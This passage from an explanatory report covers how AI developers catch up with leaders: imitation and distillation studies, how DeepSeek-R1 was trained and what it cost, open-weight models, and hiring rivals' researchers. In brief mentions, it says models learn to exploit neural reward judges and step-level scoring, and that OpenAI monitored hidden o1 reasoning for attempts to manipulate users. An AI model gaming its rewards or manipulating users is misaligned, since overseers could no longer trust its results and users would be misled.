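| Base model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT data | Narrow data on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

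Training on the narrow data closed seven points of the eleven-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while training on the much bigger broad dataset lowered the model's score by five points. Some of that loss may reflect the form of the answers more than forgotten facts, because the benchmark counts only exact matches. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data conflicted with what the tests required.

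"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" measured style to explain why raters liked imitation models that had improved little on benchmarks. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked about two methods of reinforcement learning, one imitation model gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was wrong throughout while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. Crowd workers who did not know the subject were unlikely to notice. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as a judge, which also undermines Vicuna's 90% figure, since that came from GPT-4's ratings.

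Using a larger base model, however, improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly affects how it presents them. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of a pretraining set, so they thought it unreasonable to expect that data to make up the difference in ability. Fine-tuning on answers that require knowledge the student model lacks may even do harm, because it trains the model to guess confidently.

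This implied that a lead built on a better base model was fairly safe from copying. A company that took someone else's base model and relied on its own fine-tuning data was easier to copy, since a rival with an equally good base could cheaply reproduce the result. Imitation did remove the need to pay people to write examples, and the imitating models also picked up much of ChatGPT's reluctance to produce toxic text.

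The study had limits, several of which its authors pointed out. ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap. They tried only simple ways of collecting data and did not use the teacher to grade a student's own attempts. No base model was larger than 13 billion parameters. They explicitly limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and left open the possibility that a much larger and more varied set of outputs would do better.

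### Training on explanations

Within weeks, in June 2023, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft tested that possibility with Orca, another model built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. They argued that earlier imitators had learned from answers that were too short and too few. They collected about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, adding instructions to reason step by step or justify the response. They trained Orca on ChatGPT's answers first, then on GPT-4's.

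Multiplying 17 by 24 illustrates why an explanation could help. If the teacher answers only "408", the student has to learn to produce the answer in one step. If the teacher writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the two add up to 408, a modest model may already be able to do each step. The student learns to combine the steps and can reuse the procedure on other numbers.

Orca scored 49.7% on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 48.9% for ChatGPT and 23.3% for Vicuna, which had a base model of the same size. On AGIEval, a set of questions from admission and professional exams, Orca scored 41.7%, compared with 47.2% for ChatGPT and 29.3% for Vicuna. GPT-4 scored much higher than Orca on both. Both tests have definite answers and are scored automatically, so a confident tone could not explain Orca's results.

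The comparison does not prove that the explanations were responsible. Orca was trained on over 80 times as many examples as Vicuna, and its questions came from a large collection of academic language tasks, which look more like benchmark questions than ShareGPT chats do. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works when the training data resembles the test. Orca's results do refute the broader reading of their paper, that a weak base model could gain only style from a stronger model's text.

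Orca 2 followed in November 2023, built on Meta's newer Llama 2. Mitra and colleagues reasoned that a small model should not always solve a problem the way a large one would. They told the teacher model which strategy to use for each kind of task, such as working step by step, recalling relevant facts first or answering directly. They then removed those instructions from the student model's training examples, so the student had to learn which strategy suited each task. On reasoning tests, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions matched or beat models five to ten times their size. Like Gudibande and colleagues, they cautioned that this kind of training does not necessarily give a model new knowledge. It teaches the model how to solve tasks, but its knowledge remains limited by pretraining.

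### How much of the 2023 conclusion survived

Reasoning models made the teacher's text much more valuable because their long traces include false starts and corrections as well as the steps that lead to the answer. At least in mathematics, later results overturned the claim that imitation closes little of the gap in problem solving. According to Epoch AI, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, compared with R1's 97.3%.

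The claim about knowledge held up better. The same student scored 49.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while R1 scored 71.5%. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. A trace can show a student how to derive an answer, but reasoning can't supply a fact the student never learned, such as a singer's name.

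The later successes are also consistent with the 2023 paper's advice to start from a better base model, because Qwen2.5 was much stronger than the first LLaMA. The amount of data had grown too. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around four billion tokens of text, about 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. Since base models, data and traces all changed together, we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the traces alone.

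Training on a stronger model's text also remained unreliable. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen training on a particular model's outputs unexpectedly make the student model worse, and it calls working out how to use such data a research problem in itself. A trailing developer therefore needed a good base model and people who could run the experiments, as well as access to the stronger model. Once reasoning models arrived, it also needed their reasoning traces, which leading companies hid by default.

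## DeepSeek-R1 and the release of weights and recipes, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm for the model's ability, but does not describe the algorithm, the training data or the model's size. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning traces and showed users only a summary written by the model. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user, so it did not train the model to make that reasoning comply with its policies. It did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals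 from training on o1's reasoning.

The announcement still showed well-equipped rivals what to try and roughly what results to expect. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Charts showed accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and as the model spent longer on each question. OpenAI also published the reasoning for a few sample problems and noted that the model learned to correct its mistakes and change its approach when stuck. Epoch AI reports that several developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

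DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1. An accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explained the training. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. It was weaker than o1 on the science questions of GPQA (71.5% to 75.7%) and much weaker on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%). On the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after DeepSeek had trained R1, R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80%. R1's mathematical ability therefore did not come only from having seen the test questions.

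### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base without any supervised fine-tuning. V3-Base is the pretrained model behind V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because its mixture-of-experts design sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks.

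DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them. The program compared mathematical answers with the known ones, ran code against test cases, and gave a further reward for using the tags correctly. The roughly 80,000 questions used in this training covered mathematics, coding, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. It also avoided using another neural network as the judge because it had seen that models learn to exploit such judges' mistakes.

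The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), was one that DeepSeek's researchers had proposed earlier in 2024. It compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward of the 16 attempts and s is their standard deviation. Suppose that four attempts are right and earn 1, while twelve are wrong and earn 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep any single update small. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describing this as rewarding whichever guesses turn out to be correct.

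If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, so the base model has to be good enough to succeed sometimes. DeepSeek's first trials, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models' answers got longer, mostly through repetition.

The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict rewards. GRPO omits this network, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, proximal policy optimization came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefits were these savings and its convenience.

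Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, though this stage of training included no examples of such reasoning. The pretraining data probably included some, since DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of text containing worked reasoning.

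R1-Zero also mixed Chinese with English and was poor at following ordinary instructions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 itself in four stages, again starting from V3-Base.

1. It fine-tuned the base on a few thousand starting examples. R1-Zero had written the solutions, and programs had kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, V3 rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.
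2. It repeated the reinforcement learning with checkable answers, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer a wider set of questions several times, and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, many from V3's fine-tuning data, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time including general requests, which neural networks scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In a longer trial, the helpfulness score had kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

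*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version that Nature published in September, reports the model's scores after each training stage. The benchmarks include IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and Arena-Hard, in which another model judges answers to users' requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Arena-Hard |
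|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced nearly all of R1's ability on AIME. The starting examples lowered the AIME score, and the remaining stages mainly made the model pleasant and practical to use.

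DeepSeek also described methods that had not worked. For example, it had tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found that steps were hard to define and check, and that the model could easily exploit the scoring. Rivals could skip such experiments or approach them differently. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been influenced by R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

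DeepSeek did not release the training data, however, so a follower could copy the procedure closely but had to collect its own questions and answers. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a commentary that criticizes the Nature article for the missing data and for results that are difficult to reproduce.

### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's low costs attracted as much attention as its scores. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, lost almost 20% of its market value within days of R1's release, by the account in Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). The best-known figure, $5.6 million, is for V3 rather than R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it from the time the company used on Nvidia's H800 chips:

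| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported number of GPU-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours. This estimate assumes that the published number of training tokens is accurate, but it gives no sign that DeepSeek understated the hours.

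DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data from the figure. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips, since the $2 is an assumed rental price. If the ratio of total compute cost to final-run cost was the same as Rethink Priorities estimated for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, V3's total compute cost was roughly $20 million. The true ratio could easily be higher, since Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

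In September 2025 DeepSeek added that turning V3-Base into R1 had cost $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at the same assumed price. That sum includes training R1-Zero and creating the fine-tuning data, but not training the base model or running preparatory experiments on smaller models. A Reuters report carried by Slashdot cited the figure alongside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. The two figures are not comparable, because DeepSeek's covers only the further training of an existing base model.

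*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. Epoch AI says many claims about R1's low cost are overstated. It estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. A tenfold reduction in training compute in four months would still be impressive.

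The $294,000 spent on training R1 from V3-Base may matter more to other trailing developers than the $5.6 million spent on V3's official training run. Once DeepSeek had released V3-Base, anyone with a similar budget and the necessary skill could attempt the same step without paying to train the base model.

### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek also tested whether R1's reasoning would transfer to other companies' models. It used the collection from stage 3, which contained 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. It fine-tuned four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two of Meta's Llama models on this text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, to see whether the model could do as well without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* gives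 these scores, as percentages (LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems):

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 billion, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7 billion, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 14 billion, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32 billion, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32 billion, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
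| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics, but it scored far lower on science and programming. Larger students did better on every test, although the comparison by size isn't quite fair because the two smallest started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, which probably raised their mathematics scores.

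Among the 32-billion-parameter models, the one distilled from R1's traces did better on every test than the one trained by reinforcement learning, with a lead of 25.6 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that smaller models trained by reinforcement learning alone may need enormous compute and still not match a distilled model. It ran this comparison only once, at one size. The two methods can also be combined, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve the smaller models substantially. It said advances beyond existing abilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

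This fine-tuning was cheap. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training a 32-billion-parameter model for three passes over 4.3 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining. If the chips ran as efficiently as they did for V3, the job would need about 2,000 GPU-hours, or $4,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. Small jobs usually run less efficiently, so the true figure is probably higher. Creating the fine-tuning data had cost DeepSeek about $10,000 by the same accounting. Almost all the cost of producing a good small reasoning model came from developing the base model and the teacher, both of which were now free to download.

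### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's answer

In January 2025, press reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, some of R1's ability would have come from a rival's models, and its low cost would be less remarkable.

DeepSeek answered in September, when Nature published the peer-reviewed paper along with the company's exchanges with the referees. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. According to the paper's supplement, V3-Base trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have picked up some knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denied adding such text on purpose in the last phase of pretraining.

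Sun found the rebuttal about as convincing as one in a publication could be. Lewis Tunstall, a referee and an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But other developers' attempts to replicate the method suggested to him that it worked well enough without them.

Another DeepSeek experiment supports this view. The company applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out, so the base model could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. R1 scored far higher, but its base model was much larger. DeepSeek's case is also stronger because OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, which left few complete traces to copy.

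These answers cover reasoning examples and pretraining text. They leave more doubt about the general fine-tuning data that R1 inherited from V3, where ChatGPT's answers could have been useful even without long reasoning. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes a statement that DeepSeek obtains proprietary data sets from outside suppliers, and outsiders cannot inspect them. OpenAI's models probably contributed something to V3-Base through the web, but copying their reasoning is unlikely to be the main explanation for R1. The accusations American companies made against DeepSeek and others in 2026 concern later conduct and rest on different evidence.

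### What open weights give a follower

The main advantage of open weights over a paper or an API is that they give a follower a working base model. The follower can skip pretraining, normally the most expensive part of the final run, and go straight to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Access to the model's full output probabilities, which distillation in the strict sense requires, may matter much less. DeepSeek had these probabilities for R1 and still trained its Qwen and Llama student models on text alone.

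Downloaded weights are safer to depend on than an API, whose provider can close an account, raise prices, hide more of the output or withdraw the model. The owner may also permit the follower's use of the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, a standard software license that allows almost any use, unlike OpenAI's terms. Open weights help followers more than leaders, since a company with a better model gains little from a weaker one.

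A trailing developer still needs hardware to run open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, has more than a trillion parameters and takes up over 600 gigabytes. Understanding AI mentions an enthusiast who ran a compressed version on a personal computer at half a token per second, far too slow for producing training data. And a company that builds only on open weights starts from the best open model, which is some way behind the frontier.

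### Who built on them

Other Chinese companies moved first. An analysis by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarized in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that publish strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai). They could build on one another's work as well as that of the American leaders.

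Before R1, Meta's Llama models were the most prominent open-weight models. By September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had replaced them as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, and 63% of the new fine-tuned models there that month were built on Chinese models. Over the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of all downloads and American developers had 15.8%. These counts measure popularity, and a student's experiment counts as much as a company's product. The 63% figure does show which models people chose to adapt when they could choose freely.

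Much of the Western use came from companies that build products rather than models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Manus, a startup that Meta later bought, ran its AI agents on Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national AI program began building its main model on Qwen.

An American company, Thinking Machines, also reportedly used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, along with other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) attributes this to a South China Morning Post report. It is unclear how much of the data came from Kimi or how much it helped. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Claude, its own model. If both the report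 and the accusation are right, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originally come from Claude, another American model.

Many Western companies avoid Chinese models. Several people told Understanding AI that their organizations could not use them because of compliance rules or concern for the brand. Some companies worry that the developer has trained hidden flaws into a model, which nobody can rule out without the training data. In US government tests, DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) as comparable American models.

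These companies gained a strong American alternative in August 2025, when OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models in almost six years. The Stanford researchers see the release as a response to Chinese competition. The models reason well, but the larger one answered only 16.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly, versus about 50% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1. A trailing developer that needed a base model with broad factual knowledge would have to use a different one.

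### Why companies open or close their weights

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay that called open models the way forward. He argued that they protect users' privacy, become safer as more people examine them, and improve as outsiders contribute. Openness can also help a company behind the frontier commercially. Customers have little reason to pay for a closed model that is slightly worse than the leader's, but many will try a free one, and some will then pay its maker to run it. A developer with the best model gives up much more by releasing it, since rivals can sell the same model without having paid to train it.

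Companies have changed their policies on releasing weights as their competitive positions changed. Baidu's chief executive had defended closed models, but after DeepSeek's success the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Meta moved toward closed models. According to Epoch AI, by April 2026 Meta had reportedly considered abandoning its largest Llama 4 model in favor of a closed one, and was expected to keep its next generation closed at first. Just before Epoch AI published its essay, Meta said it planned to offer open versions "eventually".

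In 2025 Alibaba released the weights of good Qwen models in nearly every size but kept those of the largest, Qwen3-Max, private. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving further toward closed releases. Yet a Chinese commentary that ChinaTalk translated in September 2026 lists Qwen 3.8 Max among recent open releases, along with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM 5.2. It also rates a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8, which runs on consumer graphics cards, as good as the best closed model of six months earlier.

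The commentary is an opinion piece, but it is blunt about the motives. Its author argues that American companies that deploy the large Chinese models also pay Moonshot and Alibaba, and that openness wins allies. When the US government planned to restrict American companies' use of open models after K3's release, more than 270 companies and organizations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed an open letter supporting such models. The author doubts that so many would have defended a closed Chinese product. For now these motives keep the weights of strong models available, but they could weaken if a Chinese developer took the lead and had more to gain from selling access. The Stanford researchers add that a serious accident or a security scare could lead Beijing to restrict open releases. In either case, followers would keep the weights they had already downloaded but would not get the next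 generation.

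## Hiring rivals' researchers, and the limits on it, 2021 to 2026

After the leading companies stopped publishing their methods, rivals could still hire the people who had developed them. Anthropic, a frontier developer, began this way, and Meta spent billions of dollars in 2025 trying to return to the frontier by doing the same.

### What a researcher takes along

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson distinguished information, which can cross the world in seconds, from tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing the work. Tacit knowledge spreads mainly when those people change jobs.

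Training a large model takes a lot of tacit knowledge. An engineer who had already seen the training failures that held up Zhipu AI for months in 2022 would probably have found their cause in the first week. Rethink Priorities blamed the slow copying of GPT-3 partly on a shortage of engineers with this kind of experience.

Researchers also remember what failed, which papers seldom report. Suppose a developer is considering 30 changes to its training method, three of which would help, and each test costs $2 million in compute. A new hire who saw 20 of the useless changes fail at a previous employer would save the developer $40 million of the $60 million needed to test them all, and nearly five months if each test takes a week and they run one after another. In practice the saving is smaller, because a result obtained with one company's data and model sizes may not hold with another's, and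 some ideas that failed on last year's models work on this year's. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that hiring has not replaced their own testing.

A researcher's sense of what to try next is the hardest thing to write down. Someone who has watched several generations of models improve has some idea which small gains will hold up in a much larger training run, and can help a poorer company avoid expensive mistakes.

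US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished source code and training data usually qualify, but an employee's general skill doesn't. The boundary is unclear because a researcher who takes no files may still remember an unpublished design choice that belongs to the old employer.

### Teams that left to found companies

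In 2021 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, founded Anthropic with several colleagues. They included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, listed first and second on OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, and Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper. Unlike Meta and Zhipu AI, they did not have to work out from a paper how to train a model like GPT-3. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic has since become a leader itself, but only after raising billions of dollars for compute, much of it from Amazon and Google.

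Mistral AI's founders had similar experience. Arthur Mensch had co-written DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's LLaMA. They started the company in April 2023, and by September had released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Mistral's tests. Yet Mistral still trails the frontier three years later. The most obvious explanation is that it has had far less money for compute than Anthropic, though the two companies differ in many other ways.

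Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. The company hired many of her former colleagues and raised about $2 billion before releasing a product, but it had trouble keeping staff. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Large companies have also hired most of a start-up's team at once. In a typical deal, the buyer recruits the founders and many of the researchers, pays to license the technology, and leaves the start-up in existence. This is quicker than buying the company and less likely to trigger a merger review. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million, and Amazon made one with Adept that June. In August Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI.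 The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, who had left Google in 2021. In July 2025 Google made a similar deal, reported at $2.4 billion, with the coding start-up Windsurf. These deals mostly moved know-how from small developers to some of the richest companies in the world.

### What Meta's hires had produced by late 2026

Meta comes closest to a test of how much new staff can help, because it was already one of the largest buyers of AI chips when its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. Critics accused the company of training the models on test questions, which a Meta executive denied. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang Meta's chief AI officer. It then recruited rivals' researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according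 to the newsletter article *Life After Llama*.

ARY News' *Meta targets 2026 launch for new image and video AI models* (2025) reported in December that several of Meta's new researchers had already left. Yann LeCun, the company's long-serving chief AI scientist, had announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The Decoder reported that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. It was weaker on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) described it as competitive with rivals but not ahead across the board. Fortune (2026) reported that an updated version still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best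 models on a coding leaderboard in July.

Meta came much closer in October with Muse Wonder and the more expensive Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives Muse Wonder Full 56 points on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index's tests, so the April and October scores may not be comparable. On a health benchmark, Muse Wonder Full came third, three points behind Opus 5.5. Meta had gone from well behind to roughly level with the leaders' released models in 16 months.

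The new hires may not have closed the gap alone. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, notes that Meta also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure over the same period and trained the Muse Wonder models at a new data center that draws about a gigawatt of power. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, partly to offset that spending, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*.

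Published research probably helped too. Llama 4 Maverick was not a reasoning model, and by the time Wang arrived, DeepSeek had already explained how to train one. Meta could have gained many of those index points without hiring anybody. Still, Llama 4 had shown that plentiful compute was not enough by itself, and the new team probably contributed a good deal. Meta's experience doesn't show how much the same researchers would have achieved with a tenth of the chips, which is all most followers have. Most followers also could not have afforded to hire those researchers.

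### How much noncompetes slow people down

A noncompete is a contract term that bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set period, typically one or two years. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered, has refused to enforce noncompetes against employees since the nineteenth century. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids, with narrow exceptions, any contract that stops someone from working in a lawful profession, trade or business.

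Gilson argued that this rule helped make Silicon Valley. He compared it with Route 128, the technology district outside Boston, which had declined while Silicon Valley grew. An earlier study by AnnaLee Saxenian had credited California's culture of job-hopping, which carried ideas from firm to firm. Gilson replied that the law had shaped the culture, since Massachusetts, unlike California, enforced noncompetes. He also thought firms would have struggled to give up noncompetes voluntarily, because each firm benefits from hiring its neighbors' engineers but would rather keep its own. California's ban stops them all from using noncompetes to do so. The ban was an accidental result of the young state's hurried efforts to write a legal code.

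Gilson compared only two regions, so he couldn't separate the law's effect from everything else that distinguishes California from Massachusetts. In 2006 Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used a monthly US government survey to see how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers in 20 large metropolitan areas. Living in Silicon Valley raised the monthly rate by about 0.8 percentage points, or 40% of the average. Other Californian computer clusters had similar rates, which fits Gilson's theory. But in other industries Californians changed jobs no more often than anyone else, though the same law applied to them. The three economists suggested that job-hopping is particularly useful in computing because engineers' skills transfer easily between firms. They said they had no direct evidence that the law was the cause.

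A legislative mistake in Michigan provided better evidence. Michigan had banned noncompetes since 1905. In March 1985 it repealed a group of old antitrust laws, one of which contained the ban. Apparently nobody in the legislature noticed, and more than 20 pages of legislative analysis never mention noncompetes, but lawyers noticed and told their clients.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had been active before the change, in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer in the same state, and found 27,478. If M is the rate of moves in Michigan and C the rate in the other states, the effect of the change is

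(M_after / M_before) ÷ (C_after / C_before) − 1.

Dividing by the change in the other states removes trends that affected all the states. For example, if moves became 10% more common in the other states but only 1.1% more common in Michigan, the effect would be −8.1%, even though mobility in Michigan had risen. The real data roughly followed this pattern, since mobility in Michigan did not fall but lagged behind mobility in the other states.

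*Non-compete Agreements*, a later review of the research by Marx and Fleming, also gives the estimate as 8.1%. The 2008 draft had put the fall at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the figure evidently depends on how the researchers calculated it. Inventors with highly specialized skills were affected more, and became twice as likely to stay with their employer. Frontier AI researchers are specialists, so 8.1% may be too low for them. However, patent data miss people who never patent and any job held between two patents, and the study ended long before companies bid hundreds of millions of dollars for one person.

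Most noncompetes never reach a court. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition. Of those who had signed a noncompete and then changed jobs, a quarter had left the field because of the threat of a lawsuit, even though their former employers hadn't sued them. In a wider survey of engineers, nearly 70% of those asked to sign a noncompete were asked only after accepting the job, when they had presumably turned down other offers.

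These terms seem to hurt small companies most. Marx and Fleming report that inventors who changed jobs after Michigan's reversal were considerably more likely to join larger firms, which can more easily afford a lawsuit. When Google hired Vic Gundotra from Microsoft in 2006, it agreed that he would spend a year on other things before starting. A start-up with 18 months of cash couldn't wait that long. States that enforce noncompetes also lose people. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional disadvantage* that Michigan's reversal drove inventors, especially those whose work had the most influence, to states without enforcement.

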